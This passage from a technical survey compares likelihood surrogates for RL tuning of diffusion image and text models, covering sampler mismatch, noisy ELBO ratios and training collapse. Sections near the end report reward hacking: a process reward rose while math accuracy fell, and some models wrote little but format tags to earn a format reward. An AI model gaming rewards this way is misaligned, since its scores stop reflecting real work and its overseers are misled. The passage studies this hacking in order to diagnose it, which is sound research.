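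An exact image likelihood would remove some of the noise in Flow-GRPO's updates, because its gradient averages over all the paths to an image instead of relying on one. It would not remove all the noise, since Ma and colleagues traced damage in Janus-Pro to noisy updates even though that model's probabilities are exact.

The paired method also learns quickly enough to train directly on human choices, without a reward model. In a small demonstration, one of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of newly generated images over about four hours, and the model trained on these choices. Removing the reward model removes the most common source of hacking, though a test with one person doesn't show how well the method works for a wider public.

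### Training with one sampler and generating with another

Trajectory methods have to train on images from an SDE sampler, but people usually run the finished model with an ODE sampler. Tuning could therefore improve the SDE images without improving the ones users see. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues designed their memoryless noise schedule to avoid this risk.

Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, study the difference in reward between stochastic and deterministic sampling. They scale the noise added at each sampling step by a factor η, which is 0 for an ODE sampler and 1 for the standard SDE sampler. For simple Gaussian models, they prove that the difference in reward vanishes as the noising process gets longer. They also bound the difference for general models, but this bound grows with η and requires strong assumptions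 about the network.

They also tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on PickScore using DDPO with η = 1.2, and scored images from both samplers until the reward collapsed. The last column shows how much higher the SDE images scored on ImageReward, which was not a training reward.

| Training step | PickScore, SDE | PickScore, ODE | ImageReward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.82 | 20.73 | 0.160 |
| 600 | 21.90 | 21.78 | 0.028 |
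| 1,400 | 22.42 | 22.32 | 0.020 |
| 1,476 | 18.92 | 17.04 | 0.564 |

While training went well, the ODE images improved almost as much as the SDE images, and the gaps on ImageReward, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score shrank. At step 1,476, training had collapsed, PickScore was below its starting value with both samplers, and the gap had widened sharply. Sheng and colleagues measured the gap only every 200 steps before that, so it is unclear whether it widened before the reward fell or because the reward fell. On FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, which adds fresh noise at only some sampling steps, the ODE images scored higher than those from the training sampler.

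A mismatch between samplers is unlikely to explain the low aesthetic score in Choi and colleagues' unguided trajectory run. That run scored 0.78 below EPG with the ELBO and an ODE sampler, whereas the aesthetic gap between samplers in the DDPO experiment never exceeded 0.17 before the collapse. PEPG with the ELBO and an SDE sampler had the same mismatch, yet its aesthetic score was the highest of all nine runs.

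## Diffusion language models: biased estimates and training collapse

The ELBO did better in the image experiments, mainly because it is faster. But in diffusion models that generate text, training with the ELBO has repeatedly collapsed, with the reward climbing for a few hundred steps and then dropping. Different researchers blame the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood, the order in which these models fill in words, or noise in the estimates. The evidence is strongest for noise, although ordinary language models, whose probabilities can be computed, can collapse too.

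### Generating text by unmasking

A masked diffusion language model corrupts text with a blank symbol, the mask, instead of Gaussian noise. Training picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability t, and teaches the network to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones. To answer a prompt, the model starts from a fully masked answer. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once but keeps only some of the predictions, usually the most probable ones. Most experiments use two open models, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion.

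Tokens can appear in any order, so the likelihood of a text is again a sum over paths. An answer of 256 tokens has 256! possible orders, or about 10⁵⁰⁷. The usual substitute is a masked version of the ELBO:

ELBO(x₀) = E[(1/t) Σᵢ log p(x₀ⁱ | xₜ)] ≤ log p(x₀)

Here x₀ⁱ is the token at position i, xₜ is the partly masked text, and the sum covers the masked positions.

For a sampler that reveals one token at a time in random order, the likelihood of a text is the average, over all orders, of the probability of producing it in that order. The ELBO is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities. If a two-token text has a probability of 0.02 from left to right and 0.08 from right to left, its log-likelihood is log 0.05 = −3.00, but its ELBO is −3.22. A perfect network would give the text the same probability in both orders, so the gap would disappear.

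### Noise inside the DPO loss

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, tuned LLaDA with DPO on 350,000 preference pairs. They replaced each log-likelihood in the DPO margin with an ELBO:

m = β[ELBO(x⁺) − ELBO_ref(x⁺)] − β[ELBO(x⁻) − ELBO_ref(x⁻)]

They consider the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood negligible in a well-trained model and focus on the error from estimating the ELBO with a few random masks. Diffusion-DPO avoids this error by moving the average over noise levels outside the loss, but here the average stays inside.

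The estimate of the margin m is correct on average, but the loss ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) is convex, so the average loss is too high. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the estimate is either −1 or 5, with equal probability. The correct loss is 0.13, but the two estimates give losses of 1.31 and 0.01, which average 0.66.

The gradient is also biased. Its size depends on the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.12 at the true margin but averages 0.37 over the two estimates. Training therefore keeps pushing apart a pair that the model has already separated. If the true margin were −2, the same noise would reduce the factor from 0.88 to 0.63, and the model would learn less from a pair it ranks wrongly.

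Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated margin. The extra variance in the loss for one pair is at most four times the variance of the estimated margin. In the example, these bounds are 3 and 36, while the actual values are 0.53 and 0.43. The bounds are loose, but they show that reducing the variance of the margin limits both errors.

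The paper reduces this variance in three ways. It uses eight masked copies of each text instead of one, which cuts the variance of each ELBO to roughly an eighth. It draws a new masking rate for every copy instead of masking the text several times at one rate. It also gives the tuned and reference models the same masked copies, so that much of the noise cancels in the difference between their ELBOs.

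The table shows how these choices affected the variance of the margin and scores on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), HumanEval (programming) and Arena-Hard (open-ended requests).

| Masked copies | Masking rates | Same copies for both models | Variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaDA) | – | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
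| 4 | 1 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |

The version with eight copies became LLaDA 1.5, which beat the untuned model on all nine benchmarks in the paper. Lower variance generally went with better results, but sometimes only weakly. Using different copies for the two models raised the variance a thousandfold, yet the GSM8K score fell by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score improved. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra variety of masks may help on some tasks.

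The same problem arises when people rate single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang et al., 2025) introduced ELBO-KTO for such data. The method raises the ELBO of a good answer relative to the reference model and lowers that of a bad one, after subtracting the average change in the batch. The loss is again curved, and its bias has a similar bound. An automatic judge preferred the tuned model to LLaDA in 65.9% and 62.3% of comparisons on two datasets.

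### Surrogates for online training

For online training, GRPO needs the policy ratio of each new answer, and researchers estimate it in several ways.

d1 masks the entire answer and predicts every token in one pass. *DiFFPO* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main weakness of this method: each token's estimated probability depends on the prompt but not on the rest of the answer. Suppose a model answers either "yes please" or "no thanks" with equal probability. The one-pass estimate gives both "yes please" and "yes thanks" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0. Zhao and colleagues measured the mismatch between the estimated and true token probabilities and found that it grew with every generation step. Their method reduces the mismatch by also using one partly finished version of the answer.

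A second group of methods, including ESPO, computes the ratio as exp(ELBO − ELBO_old), usually from five or fewer masked copies. SPG, a related method, uses the ELBO only for answers with above-average rewards. For the others, it uses an upper bound on the likelihood, because lowering a lower bound does not guarantee a lower likelihood. Diffusion-DPO has the same problem with lower bounds.

Other methods multiply the probabilities of the tokens revealed at each step of the path the sampler took. *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes *TraceRL*, which trains on such paths. The product is the exact probability of the tokens given the order in which they were revealed. If the sampler chose positions deterministically from the partial text alone, each text would have a single path, and the product would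 be the exact likelihood of the text. However, scoring the whole path takes one network evaluation per step.

### Two mismatches

*GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ELBO methods train one model and sample from another, for two reasons. There is a gap between the ELBO and the likelihood, and the ELBO assumes random masks while the sampler reveals the most confident tokens first. If the sampler always reveals the right-hand token first in the two-token example, the text's log-probability is log 0.08 = −2.53, compared with an ELBO of −3.22 and a log-likelihood of −3.00 for random orders.

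The second mismatch is worse for text than for images. With a perfect image model, adding noise to finished images produces the same intermediate states as sampling. But even a perfect text model, if it uses a confidence rule, goes through different partial texts than random masking produces. It can also produce combinations such as "yes thanks" if it reveals several tokens in one step, because it chooses them independently.

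GDSD, the method, avoids the policy ratio. It masks a generated answer at random and trains the network to make the log-ratio of its predictions match the answer's advantage A:

L = E[(log[p(x₀ | xₜ)/p_old(x₀ | xₜ)] − ψA)²]

The constant ψ controls the weight of the reward, and a similar squared term can keep the model close to the reference. An optional centering step subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position.

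On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, the method with centering raised Dream's average accuracy to 91.4%, compared with 71.8% for ESPO. This 19.6-point gain was the largest, and about half of it came from centering. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 66.8% for ESPO. The gains on LLaDA were between 0.6 and 5 points, and its training rewards rose more steadily than with earlier ELBO methods.

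These results do not show that the two mismatches caused the earlier methods' problems. GDSD still trains on randomly masked answers instead of the partial texts that the sampler visits. Without centering and the reference term, its first update after sampling points in the same direction as an ELBO policy gradient, apart from the weight on each masking rate. The methods differ in later updates, when ESPO exponentiates a noisy difference and GDSD squares one. GDSD's stability could therefore come from handling noise better.

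### From noisy ratios to collapse

For the claim that the mismatch can cause collapse, Tang and colleagues cite Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*. That study mainly blames noise. When Zhong and colleagues trained all of LLaDA's weights with GRPO, the reward collapsed after about 300 steps. They explain the collapse with the formula

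estimated ratio = exp(change in ELBO) · exp(estimation error)

The exponential turns moderate errors into extreme ratios. If the error is normally distributed around zero, a standard deviation of 1 multiplies the average ratio by 1.6, and a standard deviation of 3 multiplies it by 90. In the reported experiments, the estimated ratio for a single answer could reach 100,000.

GRPO's upper clipping limit caps the effect of these ratios only for answers with a positive advantage. For an answer with a negative advantage, a ratio of 100 makes the update 100 times as strong. This is reasonable in an ordinary language model, where a large ratio means a bad answer has become much more likely. When the ratio is estimated, however, it may be large only because of an unlucky choice of masks. The oversized update moves the model further from the one that generated the answers, which makes extreme ratios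 more likely in the next update.

In the most informative experiment, Zhong and colleagues deliberately increased the noise in the estimated ratios. For some answers, they paired masks that were easy to fill in with masks that were hard, which made the ratios more extreme without changing the answers or rewards. ESPO, which had collapsed late in normal training, collapsed immediately. This comes close to a direct test of the surrogate, because only the errors in the estimate changed. It shows that noise can cause collapse, but because the added errors were artificial, it doesn't show how much of the original collapse was due to noise.

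Their remedy, StableDRL, limits the ratio whether the advantage is positive or negative. It then divides the update by the sum of the limited ratios instead of the number of answers, so a group of large ratios cannot enlarge the update. Training remained stable for more than 1,000 steps, and the added noise reduced the reward only slightly. Removing either change caused training to collapse. With StableDRL, LLaDA's average accuracy reached 91.5% on Sudoku and 41.8% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 86.0% and 39.5% with ESPO.

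*DARE* (2026), a software framework for training these models, provides further evidence that noise matters more than bias. In its side-by-side comparison, d1 and two other methods were less prone to sudden collapse than ELBO methods, which were fragile when they used few masked copies. The one-pass estimate is crude, but it always masks the whole answer, so it should vary less from one draw to the next. *V-GRPO* (2026) reports that a simple version of GRPO with ELBO ratios was also unstable for images, and suggests that high variance was the cause.

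Other proposals also address errors in likelihood estimates. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that skipping redundant parts of the generation process reduces the variance of the likelihood estimate. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues) warns that high rewards can amplify inaccurate estimates.

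### Collapse without a surrogate

Noise in the ratio cannot be the only cause. Zhong and colleagues also saw the reward collapse when they fixed the ratio at 1, which removes that noise. SPG, which does not correct for answers from an older model, collapsed with and without the added noise. They attribute this to the growing difference between the current model and the one that generated the answers.

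Training can also collapse in ordinary language models. *CPGD* (2025) trained one with several standard methods, and almost all runs collapsed, although the probability of every token was available. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports collapse when every update uses fresh answers, so clipping has no effect.

Even computable probabilities can be inconsistent, because large training projects often generate answers with one software system and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same text. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter language model, this difference grew without limit in a run without a KL penalty, but training remained stable with the penalty. In a separate comparison, limiting extreme ratios only delayed collapse until about step 2,700, while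 using the training system's own probabilities in the numerator of the ratio prevented it.

An exact likelihood would therefore remove one cause of collapse in diffusion language models but would not guarantee stable training. Fixing the ratio at 1 does not fully test the effect of an exact likelihood, because the gradient still comes from an estimated one.

### A process reward that rose while accuracy fell

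Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) report a clear case of reward hacking, as opposed to training collapse, in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*. They wanted to reward good reasoning as well as correct answers, so they tested an existing process reward model, a network that scores the individual steps of a solution. They inserted a step marker after every 16 generation steps and averaged the scores.

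On MATH, a set of competition problems, the process score rose steadily during training while accuracy fell. The table compares the best checkpoints from training with and without the process score, for three answer lengths.

| Training | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned LLaDA | 26.0% | 32.4% | 36.2% |
| d1's method | 33.2% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| d1's method with the process score | 30.8% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

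Choosing the best checkpoint hides some of the damage, since at two of the three lengths the model still beat the untuned one.

Xie and colleagues blame weaknesses in the process reward model. It was trained on complete solutions written in order, not on text that a diffusion model fills in out of order. It also often returned invalid values, and replacing these with zeros added noise to the reward.

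The likelihood surrogate probably played little part in the hacking, because the outcome changed with the reward while the surrogate stayed the same. All the tuned models used d1's one-pass estimate, but adding the process score lowered accuracy. Xie and colleagues also tried a different process reward, which measures how much more often the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from a partly finished solution instead of starting again. At 256 tokens, this reward raised accuracy from 37.2% to 40.0% on MATH and from 31.3% to 52.0% on Countdown. No run used exact likelihoods, so the surrogate could still have affected how quickly the hacking developed.

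This failure does depend on diffusion in another way, because the unusual generation order helped produce text that the scorer could not score accurately. A better likelihood estimate would not have changed that text's format or the scorer's training data.

### The limits of rewards with checkable answers

Most online experiments with diffusion language models use rewards that a program can verify by comparing the final answer with a known solution, checking the arithmetic or running the code. The proxy reward is nearly the same as the gold score, which leaves little room for reward hacking. Image models usually train on learned preference scores, which contain many more errors. The lack of reported hacking in text therefore does not mean that text surrogates are safer, and the frequent collapses do not show that a poor surrogate encourages hacking.

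Checkable rewards can still miss important qualities. For example, GenEval gives full marks to a bare picture. Xie and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers often wrote repetitive or meaningless reasoning but sometimes reached the correct answer anyway, so accuracy on test problems would not reveal the poor reasoning.

Programs that check format are easier to exploit. In *CPGD*, some ordinary language models avoided training collapse but learned to write little more than the tags that mark a reasoning section, which earned the format reward without any useful reasoning. Their training used exact token probabilities, so models can hack checkable rewards even without a likelihood surrogate.

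### Training along the generation path

In October 2026, Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, introduced PACT, which needs neither the likelihood of a whole answer nor a clipped ratio. It uses the exact probabilities of the tokens revealed at each sampled step. The method starts from the best distribution over paths under a KL penalty, which changes the probability of a step from partial text x to partial text x′ as follows:

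p_opt(x′ | x) = p_ref(x′ | x) · h(x′)/h(x), where h(x) = E_ref[exp(r/β) | x]

The value h(x) measures how promising a partial answer x is if the reference model completes it. Suppose the reference model reaches the correct answer 20% of the time from x and 50% from x′. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the step from x to x′ should become 2.5 times as likely.

In image models, a path penalty biases the optimum because the starting noise varies. In masked diffusion language models, every path for a prompt starts from the same fully masked answer, so that bias disappears. If training followed the formula exactly, the finished texts would have the distribution p_opt.

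PACT uses exact token probabilities, but its objective only approximates the formula. A small added network estimates log h(x), but training pulls its output toward the average of r/β, which is easier to estimate. In the example, those averages are 2 and 5, and taken alone they would make the step about 20 times (e³) as likely, instead of 2.5 times. The loss also leaves out the probability of choosing each position. Singh and Belilovsky acknowledge both approximations.

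With 256-token answers, PACT raised LLaDA's accuracy from 79.2% to 89.1% on GSM8K, from 32.4% to 44.4% on MATH500, from 24.2% to 79.9% on Countdown and from 26.9% to 99.5% on Sudoku. Its average across the four benchmarks was 78.2%, compared with 74.5% for the next best method.

The results also weaken the objection that path methods need too much compute. PACT scores only 16 of the 128 steps in each path, and scoring 8, 32 or 64 made little difference to accuracy. A full run took 165 GPU-hours, compared with 150 for AGRPO, which applies an ordinary policy gradient to path probabilities, but PACT reached AGRPO's best GSM8K accuracy in about half the computing time. AGRPO averaged only 61.9% in this comparison, so exact path probabilities alone do not explain PACT's success. That average may understate AGRPO's performance, because the AGRPO paper reports 79.7% on Countdown, while the rerun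 reached 42.2%.

A comparison with TraFL gives more direct evidence about the surrogate. TraFL has the same kind of target and a squared loss, but estimates the likelihood of the whole answer from four masked copies. Singh and Belilovsky tried TraFL with three values of β on GSM8K. At the lowest value, accuracy stayed near the untuned level. At the middle value, accuracy peaked at 83.4% by step 300 and then declined. At the highest, the reward collapsed. PACT was still improving at step 775.

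PACT and TraFL differ in more than the likelihood estimate, because PACT also gives each step its own target while TraFL gives one to the whole answer. The TraFL runs used Singh and Belilovsky's own implementation, which could have put TraFL at a disadvantage. PACT's tests all used checkable rewards, so they are evidence about training stability but don't show whether exact path probabilities would reduce hacking of a learned preference score.
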